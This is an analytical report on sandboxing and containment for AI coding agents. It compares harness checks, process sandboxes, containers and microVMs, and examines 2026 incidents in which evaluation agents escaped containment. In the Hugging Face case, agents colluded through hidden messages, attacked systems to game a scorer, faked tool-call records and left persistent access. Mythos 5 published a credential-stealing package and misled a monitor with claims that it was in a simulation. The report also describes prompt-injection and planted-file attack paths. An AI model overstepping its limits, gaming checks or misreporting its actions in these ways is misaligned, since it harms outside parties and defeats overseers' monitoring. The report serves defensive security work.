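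Part of the loss came from the model. GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls, and when Costa and colleagues switched to the reasoning model o1, the lead over the basic agent rose to 16 points. Today's models would probably do better. But in most of the failures Costa and colleagues inspected, the policies were working as intended. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A better model still wouldn't complete those tasks, because the policy forbids what the user asked for.

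A coding agent has the same difficulty because it has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next. That may be one reason the main products haven't adopted these designs. In May 2026, McKerchar found no mainstream harness that had adopted CaMeL or Dual LLM, and named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI among those that had not. In October, Li and colleagues still described coding agents as sending the user's request, tool output and file contents to a single model. Products such as Claude Code do, however, already use permission prompts and classifiers.

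### A refusal that binds only one tool

Every control in this section assumes that the harness can tell from a tool call what the call will do. That is reasonable for a file tool, which receives a path that the harness can compare with the workspace. The assumption is harder to justify for a shell, the program that runs typed commands, or an interpreter such as Python's. In those cases the harness receives the text of a program, which may not determine which files it will open until it runs. Once started, the program calls the operating system directly.

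Li and colleagues tested the difference on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with approvals switched off. They first replaced the model with a script to see what each harness would block regardless of the model's choices. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the workspace, while the other two harnesses allowed them. A shell command could write there in all three. They then put a real model in charge of Gemini CLI, with no attacker involved. The model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

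Five runs are few, and they are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The conditions were also permissive, since Codex normally confines its commands with a kernel sandbox and Claude Code normally asks the user. The experiment shows that a path check alone gives little protection. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for network access. The built-in tools for fetching web pages in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but a shell command reached a forbidden internal machine under all three products.

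Data labels don't solve the problem of the shell. FIDES requires a specification of what each tool may read and write, and an unrestricted shell may read and write everything in the user's account. The output of every command would then count as both secret and untrusted, and the planning model would have to work while seeing almost none of it.

Another option is to remove the shell. McKerchar describes "sealed" tools, in which a separate process holds the credentials and makes one fixed kind of request, so the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters. That could work for a few sensitive services, such as payments. But a coding agent needs to run the project's own programs and tests, and the operating system's permissions determine what those programs can reach.

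## The view that only the operating system can set a firm limit

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, mainly because the harness has no control over programs once they have started. A kernel limit covers every process in the sandbox, however it started. The guidance comes from NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

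A kernel limit also works the same way whatever caused the action. Anthropic argues that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whether the attempt comes from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, goes further and treats the agent itself as the adversary, calling the reason it turned hostile immaterial. Microsoft makes the same argument in *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a product announcement from October 2026: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." In its example, which involves no attacker, a developer asks an agent to update a website, and the agent decides that the quickest way is to change the live server's configuration. That may be a reasonable way to do the task, but the developer never meant to allow it.

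Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain access. The company says that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that it now grants such access routinely. All three companies profit when customers run agents with less supervision, so they have an interest in this view. Anthropic's account still deserves more weight than most vendor advice because much of it describes the company's own failures.

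### What NVIDIA would require

NVIDIA lists three mandatory controls. The sandbox must block network connections except to known destinations, because an attacker needs a connection to steal data or operate the machine remotely. It must block writes outside the workspace, where an agent could alter a start-up script or replace a program the user runs every day. It must also stop the agent from changing agent and editor configuration files, even inside the workspace, because other software often acts on those files outside the sandbox.

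On the developer's laptop, the limit on writing prevents outcome (c), the start-up entry, because that entry lies outside the project folder. The ban on configuration changes prevents outcome (d), since NVIDIA counts an agent's standing instructions as configuration. Users must then edit those instructions themselves, because NVIDIA would not let them approve even a single change by the agent. If the agent needs some network access to do its work, the network control reduces the risk of outcome (a), the stolen secret, but doesn't eliminate it.

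NVIDIA allows exceptions elsewhere. A company bans access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override the ban. The agent can freely read and write most of the workspace, and administrators can permit specific actions outside it, such as reading one key that a tool needs. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves each action. NVIDIA says an approval must not carry over, because otherwise a user who allowed a legitimate change to a start-up script would also have allowed a later, hostile one.

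### What each kind of isolation shares with the laptop

A process sandbox shares the most with the host, since the agent's programs run on the same kernel as everything else, usually under the user's own account. Seatbelt is the macOS version. On Linux, bubblewrap shows a process only selected parts of the disk, Landlock lets an ordinary program limit which files and network ports it and its descendants can use, and seccomp limits which system calls (requests to the kernel) a process can make. These tools start quickly because they need no second copy of the operating system. But code in the sandbox can still reach the host's kernel, and NVIDIA warns that a kernel flaw could give that code control of the whole machine.

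*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) builds a sandbox for agents' commands out of Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces every rule that the developer can write in advance. A supervisor process outside the sandbox decides whatever depends on what a program does as it runs, such as which server it tries to reach. An old attack on this kind of supervisor is to show it a harmless address, then swap the address before the kernel uses it. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so a later swap has no effect.

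Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and connecting to an unlisted server, and each turned out as the policy required. The checks show that the rules work, but none was an attempt to break out. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. The database Redis handled about 75,200 writes a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside, a difference within measurement noise, whereas in Docker, the most common container software, it reached about 76% of normal speed. When the supervisor had to check each network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a trivial delay for an agent that spends seconds waiting for a language model.

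A separate user session gives the agent its own account and desktop. The agent still shares the kernel, the applications installed for everyone and any folder open to all users, but it loses access to the user's clipboard, screen and keyboard input. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview of this for Windows testers, which stayed off until an administrator enabled it. The agent could get access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. Many people keep nearly all their personal files there, so an agent with that access could do more harm than one in a process sandbox limited to a single project. An update in December 2025 let users grant or refuse each agent access to the six folders. Separate accounts also let Windows record whether the agent or the person did something, which is difficult when both use one account. Microsoft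 says this arrangement is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations, but gives no timings.

A container gives programs their own file system, process list and network connection. The file system is built from an image, a packaged copy of the software the programs need. The programs can't see the user's files unless somebody shares them. They still use the host's kernel, so a container doesn't protect against a kernel flaw. Somebody also has to build and update the images.

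gVisor, originally from Google, places a second kernel between the contained programs and the real one. This second kernel is itself an ordinary program, and it handles system calls so that the contained code has much less direct contact with the host. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to plain sharing but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of full virtualisation. Software build tools can run slowly or fail on it, according to Wang and Zheng, because they depend on fine details of how a kernel behaves.

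A virtual machine has its own kernel and shares only chosen folders and connections with the laptop. An attacker who takes over that kernel must still get through the hypervisor to reach anything else. A microVM is a virtual machine cut down to the minimum so that it starts fast. Both use extra memory and need a second set of tools installed, and a company's security software can't monitor what happens inside them.

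Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times:

| Tool | Kind of isolation | Own kernel? | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Process sandbox | No | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap or firejail | Process sandbox | No | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | Yes | 100 ms |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | Partly | 200 ms |
| Docker, run without administrator rights | Container | No | 300 ms |

The paper describes timing tests only for Sandlock and for an ordinary Docker installation, which was about 44 times slower, so the other figures are rough. Even so, stronger isolation evidently doesn't have to mean a slower start. Firecracker has its own kernel, which the container does not, yet it starts in a third of the time.

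These delays matter more when the sandbox has to start often. An agent that runs 40 commands a minute, each in a new container, would spend 12 seconds per minute waiting for containers to start, compared with about a quarter of a second with Sandlock. An agent can also keep one container or virtual machine running, so that it waits for startup only once. According to NVIDIA, the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time that model calls take. But a long-lived sandbox collects credentials, downloaded code and files from earlier projects that a later attacker could use. NVIDIA therefore advises rebuilding it on a schedule, for example once a week.

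### Why many developers go without

Speed does not seem to be the main obstacle to sandboxing. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Among these users, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) never had. Of the 35 who never had, 60% had not considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Prasakis found respondents through a professional network, a start-up community and a security course at Georgia Tech, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of them worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general may well be lower. But some respondents may have been using a sandbox built into their agent without thinking of it as one.

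The 33 people with experience of sandboxes complained mostly about inconvenience. Eight had trouble with networking, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Prasakis designed SideKernel, a microVM for coding agents on macOS, to address these complaints. It opens the current folder automatically, makes network services inside the sandbox available on the laptop, and keeps the agent's login outside the sandbox, adding it to requests as they leave.

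Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 features, but not on speed. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. This is only mild evidence in SideKernel's favour, because Prasakis built it and also chose and ran the tests. SideKernel's conveniences also weaken its isolation. A compromised agent can destroy anything in the folder that SideKernel opens for it, and can run a malicious service that appears on the laptop. Prasakis accepts both risks in exchange for a sandbox that people might use.

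### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a different trade-off for each of its main products, depending on what the agent needs to access and whether the user can judge its actions.

The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last only for the session. Nothing runs on the user's machine, so the agent can't damage the user's files, but it also can't work on them in place. Most of Anthropic's security work here was traditional, protecting its own servers and keeping customers apart from one another.

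Claude Code needs the developer's files and programs, so it runs on the developer's machine. Anthropic added a sandbox to reduce permission prompts, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, commands can read files and write to the workspace, but have no network access by default. The sandbox cut prompts by 84%, but that figure does not measure how many attacks it prevented. Fewer prompts could improve security if people read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic does not report whether they do.

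The Claude Code sandbox can be bypassed. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get a command to run without it. The kernel enforces the limit reliably once it is in place, but putting it in place still depends on the judgement of the model and the user, which the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary.

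Claude Cowork's users are office workers, and Anthropic did not expect them to judge technical commands. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine. On the laptop, the agent could access only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own configuration folder. The user's credentials stayed on the host, and the virtual machine received a limited token for each session, which Anthropic could revoke separately. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, so neither a prompt injection nor a careless user could obtain one.

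That version was also fragile, because Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop, which calls the model and requests actions, out to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the local tool servers that users install, partly because some had to communicate with other programs on the laptop. The virtual machine still limits the files and connections available to the code that the agent runs, so Anthropic calls the effect of moving the loop minimal. But a flaw in the loop would now be in a program on the host, and an administrator who allows a local tool server has to trust it like any other installed software.

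NVIDIA's tiers suggest a way to allow some exceptions without giving the agent a general way around the restrictions. A user could approve an unusual but tolerable action, but no approval would override the ban on the most sensitive files.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft is building containment for agents into Windows. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer declares which files and network destinations a piece of work needs, and MXC applies the limits through one of several kinds of isolation. The first two were process isolation, which GitHub Copilot's command-line agent had already adopted, and session isolation with a separate account. Microsoft planned to add microVMs and Linux containers.

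An administrator can therefore infer little about the strength of an agent's isolation from the fact that it uses MXC. Developers can also choose how much of the agent to contain. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's own session while its tool calls run in containers, much like the later version of Cowork.

In its June announcement, Microsoft promised that Windows would enforce developers' limits consistently. But in the notes accompanying the preview's code, it warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". A security boundary is a line that the vendor commits to defending, treating any way across it as a vulnerability to fix. Microsoft also acknowledged that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive. On Windows, the preview could send traffic through a proxy but could not yet filter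 it by destination itself, and developers could not yet list paths to deny. An administrator who wanted to meet NVIDIA's three requirements in June would have needed other tools as well.

MXC became generally available in October. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that administrators would "soon" be able to manage it through Intune, Microsoft's service for controlling company devices. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), summarising a Dark Reading article, reported new controls that find 60 types of agent on Windows machines and use Intune and MXC to restrict the unapproved ones. The June warning was about the preview, but general availability alone doesn't make every kind of MXC container a security boundary, so administrators should confirm Microsoft's position on the kind they plan to use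 before relying on it.

### Data that leaves by an approved route

Prasakis separates the boundary between the sandbox and the laptop from the boundary between the sandbox and the outside world. A virtual machine can be excellent at isolating the laptop without controlling what the sandbox exchanges with the outside world. If the virtual machine has open internet access, a compromised agent inside it can send out everything in the shared folder.

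A list of approved destinations is the usual remedy, but Anthropic learned from an outside report that Cowork's list was not enough. The list had to include Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without the model. The report showed that a malicious file in the workspace could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The virtual machine worked as designed throughout, and the network proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

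Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything anyone can do there. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that machine's session token, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. But an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy, which would be harder if the proxy ran outside it.

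Finer network rules might not have caught this. Wang and Zheng let developers restrict web requests by type, server and path, and they note that approving a server's address alone is too coarse. But a legitimate upload and a theft can match on all three and differ only in whose account receives the file. To tell them apart, a proxy must be able to identify the user's account. SideKernel needs a similar check because it keeps the connection to Anthropic's service open, even when the user cuts off internet access, so that Claude can continue to work.

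Stolen data can also leave in traffic that doesn't look like a transfer. Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address, and an attacker can hide the data in the names it looks up. NVIDIA therefore recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers.

### Harm inside the permitted area

Isolation limits where an agent can act, but the agent can still do harm within those limits. An agent with permission to edit a project can delete the project, add a security hole to it, or leave a file that other software later runs. For folders that users share with Cowork, Anthropic offers read-only access and a setting that allows changes but not deletion. Both reduce the possible damage but make the agent somewhat less useful. An agent connected to email or a payment service can also act outside the laptop, where the local kernel has no control over what happens.

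One partial remedy Wang and Zheng offer is to have Sandlock hold back an agent's file changes until somebody has reviewed them, and then apply or discard them. This makes many mistakes reversible, though Sandlock can't recall data already sent over the network.

The operating system can also enforce different permissions for each stage of a task, so that the stage that reads an untrusted web page has no network access and the stage with network access can't open private files. Designs such as CaMeL keep hostile text away from the model that plans, and these permissions add a boundary that the kernel enforces. An attacker who takes over one stage gets only that stage's permissions, but can still corrupt the data that the stage passes on. The developer also has to find a way to divide the work, which is hard for a coding agent because it may need to read documentation, edit private code and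 download packages within a few minutes.

### The newest parts fail first

The hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp held up in all three of Anthropic's products. The failures were in code the company had written around them, such as the proxy that let the Cowork files through. In Claude Code, outside researchers found three ways for a project to run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. Anthropic fixed them by waiting until the user agrees before processing project settings. Anthropic says the standard parts have been tested more than its own code, since attackers had been working on them for years before agents existed.

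This evidence comes from one company and covers only the failures that somebody noticed. The MXC preview still fits the pattern, because one of the problems Microsoft acknowledged was in the policies its new software generated. The lesson for defenders is to focus their review on the proxy, the list of shared folders and the code that decides when the sandbox applies, and to use a standard sandbox where one is enough.

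The standard parts also have flaws, and security researchers have reported escapes from virtual machines as well as from weaker sandboxes. Unlike most confined programs, an agent may look for such a flaw by itself. One reason Microsoft gives for adding microVMs to MXC is research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

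## Whether malware needs a malicious author: cases from 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into another company's servers without instructions from an attacker. Whether anything in that incident was malware depends on the definition. NIST defines malware by the intent to do harm. Under a definition based on effect, software is malware when it works against the owner of the machine it runs on, whatever its author wanted.

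The two definitions classify ordinary viruses the same way, because people who write viruses usually intend what the viruses do. The definitions can classify a case differently when a language model writes the software or carries out the attack, because it is unclear whether a model intends anything and, if it does, how anybody would find out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do.

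*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

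Many of the agents had tasks that the benchmark's developers had unintentionally made impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the work, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group.

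According to OpenAI, the agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

The figures for messages and agents are fairly reliable, but the account of the motive relies on what the models wrote. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read much of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of those transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked the record of some tool calls. The fakes the researchers found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the scorer, not human investigators, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find.

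Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company published it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both guesses were wrong, but the clean-up did not depend on them.

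OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led its responders to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package server, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, so they took it offline and added restrictions. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the events that led to Hugging Face began the next day. OpenAI does not explain the June advice, but classifying by intent carries the risk that responders will think strange traffic is harmless because they know it comes from their company's own test.

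OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly. The agent then reached it through the package server, which agents needed to install software and which could fetch things from outside.

The harm continued after the agents stopped. A large share stopped early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and the others continued until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model, in a separate run, found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages, and began rebuilding the compromised systems.

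SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that there was no external adversary and calls the escape a classic containment failure. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* similarly calls it more of a containment story than an attacker story. Both describe the cause fairly, but the agents had also left a remote-control program running on Hugging Face's servers, which Hugging Face had to remove like any other.

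### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases of Claude breaking into real organisations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic added a fourth case that the review had missed.

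All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | Harm to outsiders | How the run ended | Actions that auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
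| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package and used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's server stopped responding | 55% |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems and left a remote-control script on one | The model recognised a real company and stopped | 7% |
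| Opus 4.6, early version | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its token budget | Not tested |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for abandoning the task did not work, and the model tried seven more times before the session ended. That behavior is hard to call malicious, but to the owner of the machine it entered, the model was still an intruder that had administrator access, had collected passwords and had changed settings.

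By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic had not noticed the incidents either, although the earliest dated from January. But the security systems of the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which most Python software is installed, removed the malicious package within about an hour.

The configuration error meant that the isolation was never fully in place, so no attack broke it. Anthropic had also left off its usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. It later ran several of these safeguards on records of the first three incidents. The classifiers that block cyberattacks would have stopped all three, even when given only the model's actions. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have caught two. It mostly failed on the research model's run, perhaps because that run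 looked like an ordinary hacking exercise and Anthropic had configured the classifier not to block such exercises.

Ending a run would have prevented further attacks by that agent, but it would not have restored the deleted account, removed the remote-control script or recovered the copied data. The published package would also have kept running wherever somebody installed it.

### What the package was to the people who installed it

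Mythos 5 put hidden code in its package to collect credentials from the fictional company's computers. Fifteen outside systems installed the package instead. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model.

The package was malware to anyone who installed it. It ran code that its description did not disclose and that could take credentials and send them to a stranger. A developer who installed it would have needed to remove it and change every exposed password, just as if a criminal had written it. In a July account, Anthropic wrote that Claude had uploaded "malware" and described Claude as believing that the repository was part of a simulation.

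A definition by intent could give the same answer, since Mythos 5 built the package to steal credentials. According to Anthropic's July account, however, the model did not intend to steal them from anyone real. The answer under that definition then depends on what the author believed about the victims, which an analyst cannot learn by examining the package.

Anthropic had the model's full written reasoning and at first took its talk of a simulation at face value, but by September it no longer did. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's tool calls one at a time, and they classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs for only about 1% of its actions.

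Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to uploading the package. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Such behaviour does not require a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

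The model's stated beliefs also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the references to a simulation led it to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. That result favours judging by effect, but the research model's incident is evidence against doing so, because the monitor would probably have missed that attack if the model had not written that it was causing harm.

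### Malware that uses an agent or a model already at hand

By contrast, the compromise of Nx, a popular tool for building software, involved a malicious attacker and legitimate agent products. Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, dates the first malicious versions to the evening of 26 August 2025 and says they stayed available for just over five hours. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) puts Nx's downloads at about 4 million a week. The malicious code stole keys and tokens, and used any copy of Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q it found on the machine to search for more.

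The code started these agents with their permission checks off, so the harness offered no protection. A program running under the user's account can generally start an agent in any way the user could. The only remaining safeguard was the model's own refusals, which were unreliable. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports tests by the researcher Paul McCarty in which agents sometimes ignored their guardrails.

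Stopping the agent would have ended its search, but the package could steal credentials on its own. Snyk told people who had installed the affected versions to change their credentials immediately, even though those versions had already been removed. The malware uploaded what it found to repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting service. CyberInsider reports that GitHub disabled the known repositories at 9:00 UTC on 27 August. That was more than ten hours after the first malicious version appeared and roughly five hours after the versions were removed.

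The Nx package is malware under both definitions. Taken literally, the definition by effect also covers Claude Code, because the agent was working against the owner while it searched for secrets. A responder who applied that definition would delete Claude Code along with the package, but deleting Claude Code would achieve little because nobody had altered it.

Other malware needs no installed agent, because it calls a model over the network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had begun using such software in active operations. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) lists five malware families from Google's findings, including Promptsteal, which a Russia-linked group used against Ukraine. According to Particle.news' *Google Reports AI-Powered Malware in the Wild That Morphs Mid-Attack*,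 Promptsteal got its commands from a model hosted on Hugging Face, while the experimental Promptflux prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite its code.

Google revoked Promptflux's access to Gemini, so a model's provider can also be a layer of defence, though not one that the victim controls. Promptflux could no longer use Gemini to disguise itself, but any copy already on a computer would still be there. Decipher's *Google* (2025) described both programs' abilities as nascent. Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still emphasised more ordinary gains, with AI making attackers more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and writing malware.

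An attacker may not need a malicious program. MITRE's *AI Agent*, entry AML.T0108 in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who take over an agent on the victim's machine and use it for command and control. They can steer it with prompt injection, keep control by changing its configuration, and tell it not to report its actions to the user. The attacker's intent is malicious, but they may have written only text, which Brodt and colleagues would call promptware. Stopping the agent would close the command channel, at least until somebody restarted it with the altered configuration.

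The ATLAS entry AML.T0108 describes a technique, not an incident, so there is no victim or detection to report. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS entries, rates the technique's maturity as "demonstrated". It rates a related technique, in which attackers hide commands in ordinary traffic to an AI service, as "realized", meaning attackers have used it in real incidents. MITRE's catalogue of defences has not yet linked AML.T0108 to any artifacts, such as files or processes that a defender could examine.

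### Intent, effect and incident response

A team that defines malware by intent must find out who wrote a program and why before classifying it. The 2026 incidents suggest that this can take a month or more. In its analysis of OpenAI's first disclosure, SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Anthropic did not revise its July account of what Mythos 5 believed until September. Both AI companies had the agents' written reasoning, which a victim would not have.

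Defining malware by its effect lets responders start at once, as Hugging Face did, but the definition covers too much. For example, a backup program with a bug that deletes photographs harms its owner, yet few people would call it malware. Actual damage is also a poor guide, because the same package ran on 15 systems and Anthropic reports a leak from only one.

A better test is what the software is built to do and whether the computer's owner would have agreed to it. An analyst can usually tell what a program is built to do by examining it, without knowing the author's motives. Mythos 5's package was built to collect credentials, whereas the backup program was built to copy files. By this test, the PyPI package, the compromised Nx versions and the remote-control programs that agents left on other people's machines are all malware, but the agents themselves are not. OpenAI's and Anthropic's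 agents ran on computers where their operators had started them, so to the victims they were intruders. A hijacked coding agent on a laptop is more like an employee's account that a thief has taken over. The team should cut off its access, find out what it did and what it left behind, and only then decide whether to restore it.

The cause matters more once the immediate danger has passed. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training produced them. Anthropic's experiments show why this could be worthwhile. When it replayed the research model's run with a working way to give up and no penalty for using it, the model always quit within four steps of finding that its target had gone. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which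 the model touched the real company's systems from about 69% to 23%. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero, though neither the notice nor the instruction would have deterred the people who compromised Nx.

Knowing an intruder's motive can also help predict what it will do next. The agents' activity against Hugging Face fell partly because they found nothing there that would help them fool the scorer, whereas a thief would have had no reason to lose interest.

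The evidence so far suggests that incidents without an attacker need the same clean-up as those with one. If they needed a different one, because they left less behind, for example, or because the agent gave investigators a complete and honest list of its changes, that would be a reason to put intent back into the definition. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but Mythos 5's answers about its own conduct depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. OpenAI's agents faked records and left behind working access for a later model. Researchers could test this more directly by giving two groups of responders the same traces of an intrusion, telling only one group who had caused it, and comparing what each group failed to remove.

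## Files an agent writes that other software later runs

A sandbox that confines an agent's writing to one project folder can work as designed and still fail to protect the developer. The developer's editor, version-control system and build tools also read that folder, and they carry out instructions they find there with the developer's full permissions. An agent that can't start a program outside the sandbox can therefore write a file that causes one of those tools to start the program, perhaps days after the agent's session has ended.

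Developer tools could run a project's files automatically long before coding agents existed. Git, the version-control system that most projects use, can run scripts called hooks whenever somebody records a change. Many editors can run a task when the developer opens a folder. An editor with Python support looks for virtual environments, self-contained Python set-ups for a single project, and may run the one it finds to identify it. A code-hosting service can run a project's automated workflows when new changes arrive, sometimes with access to secret keys. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) argues that these features were built on the assumption that people wrote such files and reviewed them in the usual way, and that agents break this assumption.

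### From the write to the later execution

In outcome (b) on the developer's laptop, the hijacked agent leaves such a file for the editor to run. Several layers handle the file, but each has only part of the information needed to detect the danger.

The model has more information than any other layer. It has read the hostile text, it writes the file, and its training probably covered what the editor does with such files. It could refuse to write the file, but the attacker designed the text specifically to get past the model.

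If the model uses the built-in file tool, the harness receives the path and contents before anything reaches the disk, so it could recognise an editor task and ask the user. A shell command can bypass that check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 77 of them, part of the cause was that the rules on built-in tools did not apply to shell commands.

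The kernel checks the write regardless of which tool made it. Because the path is inside the workspace, the kernel allows the write unless someone has listed that path as an exception. The kernel has no record of which other programs will treat the file as instructions.

After the agent writes the file, nothing may happen for hours. The agent's process ends in the meantime, and stopping the agent would not remove the file. A malware scanner would find a short configuration file like those in many legitimate projects.

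When the developer next opens the folder, the editor reads the file and prepares to run the command it specifies, with no information about who wrote it. The editor may ask whether the developer trusts the folder, but they probably answered yes months ago because it is their own project. The program then starts outside the sandbox, with access to the developer's keys and documents. Evidence that an agent wrote the file was available to both the harness and the kernel, but it is lost unless one of them recorded it.

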